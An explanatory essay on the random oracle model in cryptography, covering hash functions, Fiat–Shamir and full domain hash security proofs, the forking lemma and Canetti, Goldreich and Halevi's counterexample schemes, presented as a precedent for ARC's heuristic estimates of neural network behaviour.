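# The random oracle model as a precedent for idealized heuristic arguments

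## Hash functions, random functions and the assumption of independence

Many cryptographic schemes use a hash function, which is a fixed, public, efficient function that turns an input of any length into a short output that looks random. In security proofs in the random oracle model, cryptographers treat this function as if it had been chosen completely at random, and they assume that everyone, including the attacker, can learn its values only by querying it one input at a time. A real hash function has no randomness in it, and anyone can read its code. But the model allows proofs that nobody knows how to do otherwise, and since 1993 cryptographers have used it to justify signature and encryption schemes in everyday use. Most of those schemes have held up against attack, though some others, with equally valid proofs, are insecure with every real hash function.

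Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has been working on similar arguments. ARC wants to estimate how a neural network behaves by treating its components as statistically independent until someone finds a reason why they are not. Random oracle proofs are a useful precedent because they have had more than thirty years in which to fail, while ARC's arguments are still new.

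### What a hash function is for

SHA-256 is a typical hash function. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification, defines it for any message shorter than 2^64 bits. The algorithm pads the message, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and mixes each block into a running state with simple operations on 32-bit words, such as AND, XOR, rotation and addition. It then outputs a 256-bit message digest.

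Changing a file almost certainly changes its digest, so comparing digests is a quick way to detect tampering. In digital signatures, the signer signs the short digest instead of the long document. This is safe only if nobody can find two documents with the same digest, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more messages than digests. NIST calls the algorithm secure because finding such a pair, or a message that matches a given digest, is computationally infeasible.

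NIST's two properties are not enough for many uses. *What is the Random Oracle Model and why should you care?* (Green, 2011) gives the example of a cipher that hashes a secret key together with a counter and combines the resulting stream of bits with the message. The cipher needs a stream that looks random, and neither property guarantees that. Appending 256 zeros to every output of a good 256-bit hash function leaves matching digests as hard to find as before, but makes half of every output predictable. Cryptographers wanted a hash function with no exploitable pattern, and the natural ideal was a random function.

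### What a random function is

A uniformly random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs can be pictured as a table with one row for each of the 2^256 inputs. Each row holds the results of 256 fair coin flips, independent of all the other rows. The whole table holds 256 × 2^256 = 2^264 bits, or about 3 × 10^79.

The table of a random function cannot be compressed, as Green explains, because its entries are random data. Counting also shows that almost no such table can be produced by a short program. Programs of up to ten kilobytes are at most 80,000 bits long, so there are fewer than 2^80,001 of them, compared with 2^(2^264) possible tables. SHA-256 takes a few kilobytes of code, so it belongs to the tiny fraction of functions that have short programs, and its designers did not choose it at random.

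Proofs can still use the table through lazy sampling, which *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) sets out as a short procedure. The procedure starts with an empty table and flips the coins for a row only when someone first asks about that input. Because the rows are independent, no one can distinguish this table from one that was full from the start. A random oracle is a random function that has no code and that everyone can query. Even after a million queries, its value at a new input is as uncertain as the first value was.

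### Attackers, negligible chances and reductions

Cryptographers state security as a claim about attackers. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 2008; first appeared in 1998) describes an attacker by its computing power, how it can interact with the other parties, and what counts as success. A system is secure if every attacker with that power and access has only a negligible probability of success.

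Rosulek's textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* illustrates realistic limits by estimating the cost of computation at 2018 cloud prices. About 2^50 processor cycles cost $3.50, and 2^85 cost around $140 billion, the GDP of Hungary. The formal definitions avoid choosing a cutoff by describing how an attacker's running time and probability of success scale with a security parameter λ, such as the length of a key in bits. A feasible attacker runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A probability f(λ) is negligible if p(λ) × f(λ) tends to zero for every polynomial p, so 2^−λ is negligible and 1/λ^5 is not. This definition ensures that an attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after a polynomial number of repetitions.

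Suppose an attacker wants an input that a random oracle maps to 256 zeros. Each new query succeeds with probability 2^−256, so at least one of q distinct queries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^q, which is at most q/2^256. With 2^80 queries, the attacker's chance is at most 2^−176.

That bound needs no unproven assumption, but it concerns a very simple task. For a whole encryption or signature scheme, cryptographers usually settle for a reduction, a proof that any successful attack would yield a solution to a problem they believe is hard. Stinson's *The Random Oracle Model* uses the full domain hash signature scheme as an example. The scheme uses a hash function and a function f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can invert. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and inverts f at the digest. To check a signature, anyone can apply f to it and compare the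 result with the message's digest. The proof turns a hypothetical forger into an algorithm that inverts f at random points with some specified probability of success, so the forger cannot exist if nobody can feasibly invert f without the key.

So the theorem is conditional, but it is useful because it moves the doubt from a new scheme to an old problem that many people have tried to solve. The reduction also assumes that the hash function is a random function. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway turned proofs of this kind into a general method in 1993. Inverting f may turn out to be hard, but we know from the start that the hash function is not a random function, and it is not obvious what a proof is worth when one of its premises is false.

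### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long reasoned in a similar way about objects that are not random at all. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the paper that opened ARC's work on the subject, give the principle a name and a statement. Write E[X] for the average value of a quantity X. To estimate E[XY] without any information about how X and Y are related, use E[X] × E[Y] as the default, and revise it if someone notices a relation. The exact identity is

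E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how far X and Y tend to move together. The presumption of independence amounts to setting an unknown covariance to zero.

The assumption of independence works for some questions about prime numbers and fails for others. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)^2, and there would be about N/(ln N)^2 such pairs up to N. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, mostly because a prime x is odd, which makes x + 2 odd too and so more likely to be prime. The corrected formula agrees with actual counts, though nobody has proved it. The same argument gives the same initial estimate for x and x + 1, but there it is far too high, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

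Christiano and colleagues distinguish two sources of error here. One is chance. Even if the reasoning is sound, a particular range may contain a few more or fewer twin primes than expected. The other, which they consider more important, is defeasibility, the possibility that a relation nobody has noticed will overturn the estimate. The probabilities such an argument produces cover only chance, so it can assign probability 1 to a conclusion and still be wrong.

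### Does any input to SHA-256 give all zeros?

Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to a hash function by asking whether there is a 256-bit string x for which SHA-256(x) consists of 256 zeros. The question has a definite answer, but trying every string would take 2^256 evaluations. Their estimate of the answer assumes independence at three levels.

SHA-256 is a long circuit of elementary operations on bits. If we assume that its input is uniformly random and that the inputs to each operation are independent of one another, we can work forward through the circuit and find that essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as are the output bits. This is largely because the XOR of a fair bit with any independent bit is also fair.

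Next assume that the 256 output bits are independent of one another. Then a given input yields all zeros with probability (1/2)^256 = 2^−256.

Finally assume that the outputs at different inputs are independent. One input misses with probability 1 − 2^−256, and all 2^256 of them miss with that number raised to the power 2^256. So the chance that at least one input hits is

1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%,

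because (1 − 1/n)^n approaches 1/e as n grows. This is the attacker's formula from before, with every possible input in place of 2^80 queries. The expected number of hits is exactly 1, and the answer is sensitive to that: if the question allowed 264-bit inputs, the expected number would be 256 and the chance of finding none would shrink to about e^−256.

Christiano and colleagues remark that it is easy to find arguments that adjust the 63% by around 2^−256, but that a revision of 2^−128 "would be a major development in cryptanalysis". Small adjustments are easy because anyone can hash one string, see that the digest is not zero, and rule out one of the 2^256 chances. Reaching 2^−128 this way would take more than 2^128 evaluations, so anyone who got there with less work would have found real structure in SHA-256. A revision of the same size to the probability for a single input would be even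 more surprising, because it would raise that probability from 2^−256 to about 2^−128, and random search would then need around 2^128 tries instead of 2^256. No theorem rules this out, so confidence that it won't happen rests on the many years cryptanalysts have spent looking for such structure.

### Queries and code, averages and attackers

The 63% is the probability that at least one input hashes to all zeros. A user of SHA-256 would care more about whether an attacker can find such an input. With a random function of this size, one probably exists, but no feasible number of queries will find it. Canetti and colleagues use this task as an example of something infeasible for anyone who can only query a random oracle.

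A small change to SHA-256 shows why it matters whether an attacker can only query a function or can also read its code. The modified program returns all zeros if the input equals a certain 256-bit string s, which is written in the code, and otherwise returns the usual SHA-256 output. On a random input, the two functions differ with probability at most 2^−256, so estimates of average behaviour barely change. An attacker who doesn't know s and can only query the function wouldn't notice the change either, but one who reads the code finds s immediately.

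Querying a function is different from holding its code, and real attackers always hold the code of a hash function. This makes it hard to say what it means for a hash function to "look random". The lecture slides *Random Oracles* point out that other cryptographic functions look random to people who lack a secret key or a secret input, but with a hash function nothing is secret. Stinson therefore prefers to read a random oracle proof as a true theorem about a restricted class of attackers. The theorem covers only "hash-generic" attacks, which use the hash function's values without exploiting how it computes them.

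The other distinction is between claims about average inputs and claims about inputs an attacker chooses. A property can fail on one input in 2^256 without measurably affecting any average, but an attacker who can compute that input from the code can cause the failure at will.

### Units that behave as if independent

A neural network is also a fixed function that anyone with a copy can inspect, although in practice it is produced by training rather than written by hand. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a later ARC paper, studies one of the simplest kinds, the multilayer perceptron. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the values of the units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU,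 which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Like the code of a hash function, the weights let anyone who has them compute the output for any input and inspect every step.

Treating the units as independent means describing each unit's values over random inputs separately and ignoring how units vary together. Suppose a unit adds up two earlier units, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has variance 2 if those units are independent, 4 if they are copies of each other, and 0 if one is always the negative of the other. If the sum follows a bell curve, its average after ReLU is about 0.56 in the independent case, 0.80 for the copies and 0 for the opposites, and any error in this figure carries into the estimate for the next layer. Wu and colleagues therefore track some of these correlations from layer to layer when they estimate a network's average output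 from its weights, without running any inputs through it. ARC uses the term "heuristic estimator" for any algorithm that turns arguments into a revisable best guess.

Cryptographers replace SHA-256 with a table of random bits, and ARC replaces related units with units that are independent except for the relations someone has pointed out. Both reason about the replacement and want to rely on the result for the original, so both need to know when a conclusion about a random replacement also holds for the real object.

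## 1981–1996: Security proofs that replace the hash with a random function

Complexity theorists tried reasoning from random functions to real computation before cryptographers turned this into a method, and the theorists' version failed within ten years. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Nobody could prove that P and NP differ, so theorists studied the same question for machines with an oracle, which here is a set A of strings such that a machine can check in a single step whether a given string belongs to A. P^A and NP^A are the corresponding classes for machines with oracle A. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P^A and NP^A equal and another that makes them different, so no argument that works equally well with every oracle can settle the original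 question.

In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill chose an oracle A at random, flipping a coin to decide whether each string belongs to it. They proved that P^A and NP^A differ with probability 1, as most theorists believe P and NP do. As Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, most results about random oracles agreed with what theorists expected without an oracle, and a random oracle has no structure that could favour one answer. Bennett and Gill therefore proposed the random oracle hypothesis, under which any relation between complexity classes that holds for almost every oracle also holds with no oracle.

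### Why the hypothesis failed

The counterexample concerns interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time and some private coin flips questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier must accept true statements with probability above 2/3, and must accept false ones with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does. For example, the prover may want to show that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and will guess right n times in a row with probability 2^−n.

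IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs of this kind, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. But Chang and colleagues proved that IP^A and PSPACE^A differ for almost every oracle A, so the hypothesis is wrong in this case.

Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the number of n-bit strings in A is odd. A machine with little memory can solve it by querying all 2^n strings in turn and keeping one bit that records whether the count so far is odd. An interactive verifier has time for only a polynomial number of queries, so there is some string q that it queries with probability below 1/3. Changing whether q belongs to A flips the correct answer, but a dishonest prover can respond as before, and the verifier can detect the change only if it queries q. Its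 probability of accepting therefore falls by less than 1/3. If it accepted with probability above 2/3 before the change, it still accepts with probability above 1/3 afterwards, which is too often for a false statement. The verifier therefore fails on at least one oracle in each such pair. Chang and colleagues show that it is right on at most 2/3 of oracles at each of infinitely many lengths, whatever happened at the shorter ones, so the probability that it is always right is zero.

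Without an oracle, the verifier has a written description of the computation, so it can do more than ask about strings one at a time. It can rewrite logical formulas as polynomials, with "x and y" becoming xy and "not x" becoming 1 − x. These polynomials also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will probably expose a prover who lies about the computation. If a short program decides which strings belong to A, a prover can therefore convince the verifier that the number of these strings is odd. If A is a table of coin flips, there is no program to turn into a polynomial, and a change to one row can't be detected from the others. Replacing the program with a random table, as the hypothesis does, removes the structure that makes the theorem true without an oracle.

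Chang and colleagues also found that whether the hypothesis holds depends on small details of definition. They defined a class called IPP, which differs from IP only in that the verifier must accept true statements with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, with no required gap between the two probabilities. IPP^A equals PSPACE^A for every oracle A. Without an oracle, IP, IPP and PSPACE are all the same class, so the hypothesis holds for IPP but fails for IP. Other counterexamples had already been published, but Chang and colleagues considered theirs the most natural. They left open whether there is an identifiable group of problems for which results with random oracles match the results without an oracle.

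Cryptographers had a practical reason to make a similar inference about one scheme at a time. They did not rely on this hypothesis, which concerns whole classes of problems.

### A hash in place of the verifier

Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *How To Prove Yourself*, a paper they presented in 1986, wanted a smart card to prove its owner's identity without giving away the secret stored on it. In a simplified version with one secret, everyone knows a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number v. The card holds s, a square root of v, meaning that s² = v mod N. Finding such a root is as hard as factoring N. Each round of the proof has three steps:

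1. The card picks a random r and sends x = r² mod N.
2. The verifier sends a random bit e, the challenge.
3. The card sends y = r·s^e mod N, and the verifier checks that y² = x·v^e mod N.

A cheater who guesses e in advance can pass by choosing y at random and sending x = y²/v^e. But anyone who could answer both challenges for the same x would have r and r·s, and dividing r·s by r gives s. So a cheater who doesn't know a root passes each round with probability about 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability about one in a million. Fiat and Shamir thought this was enough for a passport or a credit card, because nobody would present a forged one at those odds.

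Fiat and Shamir call the verifier's role "passive but crucial", since its random bits carry no information but their unpredictability prevents cheating. To turn the proof into a signature on a message m, they replaced the verifier with a hash function f, a method now called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The signer computes x_1, …, x_t for all the rounds, takes the bits of f(m, x_1, …, x_t) as the challenges, and publishes the answers. A forger has to choose every x before learning any challenge, and changing one x changes all the challenges unpredictably.

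A forger can also retry in private, unlike a cheater in front of a passport officer. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a forger would need about a million attempts, so Fiat and Shamir raised the number of challenge bits from 20 to at least 72. Their signatures still took as little as 4% of the multiplications of an RSA signature.

Fiat and Shamir's security proof assumes that the hash function f is random. They concluded that no generic attack could break the scheme for every modulus N and every f unless factoring is easy. Attacks on a particular function might still exist, but they thought these would only show that the function is "demonstrably non-random". This isn't much of a safeguard, because anyone who has a function's code can demonstrate that it is not random. Security depends on whether a function's departures from randomness help a forger, and Fiat and Shamir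 gave no criterion for that. They cited a family of functions that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones, but that guarantee holds only while the seed that selects the function stays secret, and everyone who checks a signature needs the seed to compute f.

### Bellare and Rogaway's two steps

By the early 1990s, practical schemes used hash functions in many ways that no theorem covered, while schemes with proofs were often too slow to use. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed a method for bringing proofs to practical schemes. The designer first defines security in the random oracle model and proves there that the scheme meets the definition, then replaces the oracle with a concrete hash function, a step now called instantiation.

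One of their encryption schemes shows how much faster schemes with this kind of proof could be. Let f be a function that anyone can compute but only the recipient can invert. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random r and sends f(r) together with G(r) ⊕ x, where G is the random oracle and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Because G(r) is random, G(r) ⊕ x looks like random bits to an attacker who hasn't queried G at r. If the attacker does query G at r, then r can be found in the list of queries, which means the attacker has inverted f. The scheme applies f once per message, while a standard earlier scheme with a security proof applied it once per bit.

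Bellare and Rogaway wrote that all their security claims are claims about the random oracle model, and that replacing the oracle with a hash function is "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They also pointed out that a hash function has a short description, so it cannot really be like a random function.

Bellare and Rogaway's most important condition, which they did not define formally, was that the scheme be "independent" of the hash function. Suppose a signature scheme publishes its secret key whenever the oracle's value at 0 equals SHA-256(0). With a random oracle this happens with probability 2^−256, so the scheme keeps its security proof, but with SHA-256 it always happens. Bellare and Rogaway knew that such examples were easy to build and considered them unnatural. Changing the hash function fixes this example, but in 1998 Canetti and colleagues built schemes that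 no hash function can make secure.

Bellare and Rogaway's other warning was against replacing the oracle directly with a standard hash function such as MD5. Anyone who knew the length of x and the digest MD5(x) could compute the digests of certain longer messages beginning with x, without knowing x. A random function would not allow this. They recommended modified versions instead, for example cutting the output short, restricting the length of the input or hashing the input written twice. They expected a suitable choice to work for any scheme that was not deliberately designed around the exact function replacing its oracle.

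They had no proof of this thesis. They knew of no standard assumption that captured what was useful about a public random oracle, and asked whether anyone could find one. Four years later, Canetti reported in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* that there was still no general way to turn a scheme secure with a random oracle into one secure in real life, or even to say meaningfully what properties such a conversion would need.

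### A complete proof for RSA signatures

Bellare and Rogaway's proof for full domain hash signatures is short enough to follow in full. With RSA, the function that only the key holder can invert is f(x) = x^e mod N, where N is a product of two secret primes and e is a public exponent. The hash function H outputs numbers in the full range from 0 to N − 1. The signature σ on a message m is the e-th root of H(m) modulo N, and it is valid if σ^e mod N equals H(m).

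The hash is essential because, if signers took the root of m itself, a forger could choose any σ, compute m = σ^e mod N, and have a valid signature on m. The message would probably be gibberish, but the signature would still be a forgery. With the hash, the forger would have to find a message whose digest is σ^e mod N.

The proof assumes that RSA is hard to invert, meaning that given N, e and a random number y, nobody can feasibly find the x for which x^e = y mod N. Suppose that a forger succeeds with probability ε. It may request hash values, as well as signatures on messages of its choice, but it must then sign a message for which it never requested a signature. Let q be the number of different messages whose hash values it requests. We can assume that it requests a message's hash value before requesting a signature on it, since otherwise we could add the hash request.

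We now build an algorithm, the inverter, that uses this forger to find x. The inverter has no secret key, so it cannot compute roots. It plays the part of both the random oracle and the signer:

1. It picks a number t between 1 and q at random and starts a table with no entries.
2. When the forger asks for the hash value of its i-th message m_i, and i is not t, the inverter picks a random number r_i, replies with r_i^e mod N, and records m_i, r_i and the reply.
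3. When the forger asks for the hash value of message m_t, the inverter replies with y, the number whose root it wants.
4. When the forger requests a signature on m_i, the inverter replies with r_i from the table. If the request is for m_t, it gives up.
5. When the forger outputs a signature σ on m_t, the inverter outputs σ. If the forgery is on another message, it gives up.

Step 2 is the main trick. The inverter can't find the root of a given hash value, so it chooses the root first and computes the hash value from it. With the toy values N = 33 and e = 3, it might choose r = 4. Since 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, it returns 31 as the hash value and can later produce 4 as the signature.

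The forger cannot detect any of this, because all the replies have the same distribution as they would with a real random oracle. Raising to the e-th power mod N permutes the numbers from 0 to N − 1, so r_i^e is uniformly random if r_i is, and the planted value y is also uniformly random. The replies do not depend on t except in a run where the inverter gives up.

If the forger outputs a valid signature on m_t, then σ^e = y, and σ is the root the inverter wanted. The forger cannot have requested a signature on m_t earlier, because that would disqualify the forgery, so the inverter did not give up in step 4. The forger might also sign a message whose hash value it never asked for, but that value would still be uniformly random, so the signature would match it with probability only 1/N. Otherwise the forgery is on one of the q messages in the table, and it is on m_t with probability 1/q. The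 inverter therefore succeeds with probability at least

(ε − 1/N)/q.

If ε is not negligible and q is polynomial, this is not negligible either, which contradicts the assumption that RSA is hard to invert.

Almost every step relies on something that a random oracle provides and a fixed hash function does not:

| Part of the proof | What it uses | With a fixed public hash function |
|---|---|---|
| The inverter sees each message whose hash value the forger wants | Access only by query | The forger can compute hash values without asking anyone |
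| It chooses r_i first and sets the hash value to r_i^e | Control over the oracle | The hash value is already fixed, and finding r_i means inverting RSA |
| It sets one hash value to y | Control over the oracle | The hash value is fixed and will almost certainly not be y |
| The forger cannot tell y from the other replies | Randomness | The forger can compare a reply with the true hash value |
| Other hash values tell the forger nothing about an unqueried one | Independence | The code determines every value, and the values may be related |

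Controlling the oracle gives the inverter more power than the oracle's randomness does. Even if a hash function's designers had chosen it by flipping coins, the inverter could not change its values once they had published it.

### What the reduction costs

The factor of q greatly weakens the theorem's guarantee. A forger can compute hash values on its own hardware, so a designer might allow for q = 2^60. The inverter's success probability is then about 2^60 times smaller than the forger's. If nobody can invert RSA in the available time with probability above 2^−100, the theorem only shows that nobody can forge with probability above about 2^−40. The simple proof therefore loses about 60 bits of security. No known attack exploits this loss, but a designer who wants the theorem to cover the intended level of security has to use a larger N, which makes signing slower.

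*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) gave a slightly different proof with a much smaller loss. Its inverter puts y into many of the hash values instead of one. For each new message, it picks a random r_i and replies with r_i^e with probability p, and with y·r_i^e otherwise. It can sign the messages whose hash values don't contain y. If the forger produces a signature σ on one of the others, then σ^e = y·r_i^e, and dividing σ by r_i gives the e-th root of y, because RSA preserves multiplication.

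If the forger requests s signatures, the inverter can answer all of them and also use the forgery with probability at least p^s × (1 − p). This is largest when p = s/(s + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7 × s). The loss now depends on the number of signatures instead of the number of hash queries. Signatures are much harder to get because they have to come from the key holder. For a billion signatures, or about 2^30, the loss is about 31 bits instead of 60.

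Two years later Coron published a proof that a loss of about s is unavoidable. In 2012 Kakvi and Kiltz found a subtle flaw in it, which they described in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*. Coron's result holds only for "certified" functions, roughly those for which anyone can check from the public key that no two inputs give the same output. The scheme stayed the same throughout, but its guaranteed level of security rose by about 30 bits because someone found a better way to choose the imaginary oracle's answers.

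### Running the forger twice

This method does not work directly for Fiat–Shamir signatures, because a single forgery doesn't contain a square root of v. Fiat and Shamir had only outlined a proof. Pointcheval and Stern gave a full one in *Security Proofs for Signature Schemes* (1996), using a general technique they called the forking lemma. They showed that anyone who can forge these signatures in the random oracle model can also factor N.

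Their algorithm picks a random s, publishes v = s² mod N, and runs the forger while filling in a table of hash values on demand. Suppose the forger signs a message m using the values x_1, …, x_k. It almost certainly queried the hash of (m, x_1, …, x_k), since otherwise it would have had to guess all k challenge bits. Let this be its j-th query.

The algorithm then restarts the forger with the same internal coin flips and gives the same replies to its first j − 1 queries, so the forger makes the same j-th query. The algorithm replies to that query, and to all later ones, with fresh random values. The forger succeeds again on the same query with non-negligible probability, which gives the algorithm two signatures with the same x_1, …, x_k and different challenges.

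At some position i, the challenge bit is 0 in one signature and 1 in the other. The answers y and y′ at that position satisfy y² = x_i and y′² = x_i·v, so z = y′/y is a square root of v. But v has four square roots mod N, and the forger has no information about which one, s, the algorithm started from. With probability 1/2, z is neither s nor −s, and then the greatest common divisor of z − s and N is one of the secret primes.

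A forger may also request signatures. The algorithm produces them with the passport cheater's trick. It chooses the challenges and answers first, computes the x values that fit them, and then writes the challenges into the table as the hash value. A real forger can't do this because it can't choose the hash function's outputs.

The technique also works for Schnorr signatures and a variant of El Gamal signatures, both of which rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms (finding x from g and g^x). In the original El Gamal scheme, anyone can forge a signature on some random-looking message. The variant hashes the message together with part of the signature, and this small change allowed Pointcheval and Stern to prove it secure in the model.

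The journal version, *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures* (Pointcheval and Stern, 2000), gives an explicit bound. If a forger requests no signatures, makes Q hash queries and succeeds with probability ε in time T, then the algorithm obtains its two related signatures in expected time at most 84,480 × Q × T/ε. With Q = 2^60, T at least 2^60 and ε close to 1, that bound is at least about 2^136 steps, so the theorem rules out such a forger only if factoring N takes longer than that. Pointcheval and Stern also changed "proofs" in the title to "arguments", the word they now used for any security result in the random oracle model.

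The forking lemma relies more heavily on control over the oracle than the RSA proof does. The same forger runs twice with the same coin flips, but the hash of one input must differ between the runs. With SHA-256, that hash would be fixed, so the second run would produce the same forgery.

### Attacks that treat the hash as a black box

Both proofs apply only to forgers that get their hash values by querying the oracle. If a forger computes SHA-256 from its own copy of the code, the inverter has no queries to answer, and the forger might use some feature of the code that a random table lacks. Both theorems therefore fit Stinson's reading, in *The Random Oracle Model*, that such a proof rules out only "hash-generic" attacks.

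Block (2026) still teaches much the same reading in the lecture slides *CS 594*. He adds that replacing the oracle with a real hash function takes a "leap of faith", but that any cryptographic assumption takes the same leap, including the assumption that factoring is hard. The comparison is only partly right. "Factoring is hard" is a single precise claim that many people have tried to refute. The corresponding claim here would be that no attack on a particular scheme gains anything from the code of a particular hash function. That claim is different for every pair of scheme and hash function, and most pairs have had much less scrutiny than factoring.

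Stinson compares the situation with an older kind of idealized proof, about discrete logarithms. Victor Shoup proved that a generic algorithm, meaning one that treats the elements of a group of prime order n as meaningless labels, needs about √n steps to find a discrete logarithm. But in a group of integers multiplied modulo a prime, many elements factor into small primes, and an algorithm called index calculus uses those factors to find discrete logarithms much faster than Shoup's bound. For suitable groups built from elliptic curves, only generic algorithms were known when Stinson wrote. Shoup's theorem applies equally to both kinds of group, so nobody could have used it to tell which of them had a faster attack.

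## 1998: Schemes secure with a random function and insecure with every real hash

A scheme that publishes its key when the oracle agrees with SHA-256 at 0 is easy to repair, because almost any other hash function will do. In the 1990s many cryptographers believed that every failure of a random oracle proof would be of this kind. According to Canetti and colleagues, these cryptographers thought a proof in the model showed that a scheme had no "structural flaws" and ruled out generic attacks, which work for every function that could replace the oracle. On this view, any attack would have to exploit something specific to the chosen function, so users could switch to a better hash function and keep the scheme.

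In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi refuted both beliefs by constructing signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every efficient hash function.

### Families of functions

To test the method in its strongest form, Canetti and colleagues replaced the oracle with a family of functions instead of a single one. Each function f_s has a key s of k bits, and one efficient algorithm computes f_s(x) from s and x. When users set up the system, they pick s at random and publish it, for example as part of the public key of a signature scheme. Anyone who computes a hash needs s, so the attacker has it too. The SHA-256(0) trick does not work against a family, because the scheme's designer must choose the trap before anyone picks s.

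### Correlation intractability

Even when everyone knows s, a good family can make some things hard to find, such as two inputs with the same output. Canetti and colleagues generalized this to other relations that a random function would almost never satisfy.

Let R be a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a possible input and y a possible output. R is evasive if no efficient algorithm that queries a random oracle O can find an x for which (x, O(x)) is in R, except with negligible probability. The relation "y consists only of zeros" is evasive, but "y begins with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs have such an output. R is certainly evasive if each x is related to a negligible fraction of the possible outputs, because each query then has a negligible chance of success.

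A family of real hash functions is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation R, an efficient attacker given a random key s has only a negligible probability of finding an x for which (x, f_s(x)) is in R.

The Fiat–Shamir transform seems to need something like correlation intractability. A cheater can prepare opening messages that work for one particular set of challenges, and succeeds if those messages happen to hash to the same challenges. Canetti and colleagues thought correlation intractability was a natural way to express what such uses require, though nobody knew whether it was necessary or sufficient for the transform.

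They then proved that no family is correlation intractable if it accepts inputs as long as its own keys. Given any family, let R consist of the pairs

(s, f_s(s)) for every key s.

With a 256-bit output, each x is related to at most one of the 2^256 possible values of y. A query to a random oracle therefore produces a pair in R with probability at most 2^−256, so R is evasive. But an attacker who knows s can submit s. The pair (s, f_s(s)) is in R by definition, so this attack always works and requires no computation.

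A toy family with two-bit keys and outputs from 0 to 15 shows what is going on:

| Key s | f_s(00) | f_s(01) | f_s(10) | f_s(11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **9** | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 01 | 7 | **2** | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | **6** | 3 |
| 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | **14** |

R contains the four pairs on the diagonal: (00, 9), (01, 2), (10, 6) and (11, 14). A random function matches the diagonal at any given input with probability 1/16. Every function in the family matches it at one input, and the attacker can identify that input from the function's key.

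This is a form of diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Cantor changed every entry on the diagonal to get a sequence that differs from each row somewhere. Canetti and colleagues used the diagonal entries unchanged to define a relation that every row satisfies somewhere. The argument requires only that each function has a description and accepts that description as an input, so it applies however well the family is designed.

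### A trap in the signing algorithm

The next step turns the relation into an insecure scheme. It starts with any signature scheme that is secure in the random oracle model and changes the signing algorithm to check first whether the message m and its hash value are in R. If they are, the signer returns the secret key. Otherwise it signs m as before. With a random oracle, nobody can find a message that makes the signer return the key. With a hash function from the family that defines R, an attacker reads s from the public key, requests a signature on s and receives the secret key.

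This proves that no family is safe to use with every scheme. But the trap works for only one family, so users could still choose another. Canetti and colleagues needed a single scheme that would fail with all of them, and they got it by letting the attacker supply the family. To sign a message m, the new signer does the following:

1. It reads m as a program P followed by a key s.
2. It runs P with the key s on the input m, and calls the output z.
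3. It queries the oracle at m. If the answer is z, it returns the secret key.
4. Otherwise it signs m as the original scheme would.

Anyone checking a signature on m performs the same test, and accepts any signature if m passes it.

In the random oracle model, P is ordinary code and cannot query the oracle. Its output z therefore depends only on m, while the oracle's value at m is uniformly random until someone queries it, so the two agree with probability 2^−256. An attacker who tries 2^80 messages triggers the trap with probability at most 2^−176, the same bound as for finding an all-zero digest. Otherwise the scheme behaves exactly like the original, so a forger who succeeds against it with probability ε also succeeds against the original with probability at least ε − 2^−176.

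Now suppose the users replace the oracle with SHA-256. The attacker writes a message m that contains the code of SHA-256 and asks for a signature. The signer runs this code on m and compares the result with its own hash of m, which is also SHA-256(m). The two are equal, so the signer returns the secret key. The same attack works with any other hash function, however strong, because the attacker only needs to put that function's code in the message.

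Canetti and colleagues point out that one generic attacker can break all these versions of the scheme if it receives a description of the hash function as input. They attribute the earlier belief to an assumption that a generic attack could do nothing useful with a function's code except run it on chosen inputs, because reverse engineering was presumed to be difficult. But their attacker only has to copy the code into a message, which it can do without understanding it. The attack is therefore not "hash-generic", and Stinson's reading of random oracle proofs is still correct.

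### Checking a long computation quickly

The signer described above runs whatever program the message contains, so it needs a time limit in case the program never stops. A signing algorithm has to run in polynomial time, so the limit has to be a fixed polynomial, such as n³ steps for a message of n bits. But whatever limit the signer uses, some efficient hash functions take longer, and the attack fails against them. With a limit of n³ steps, for example, the signer would stop before a hash function that takes n⁴ steps had finished.

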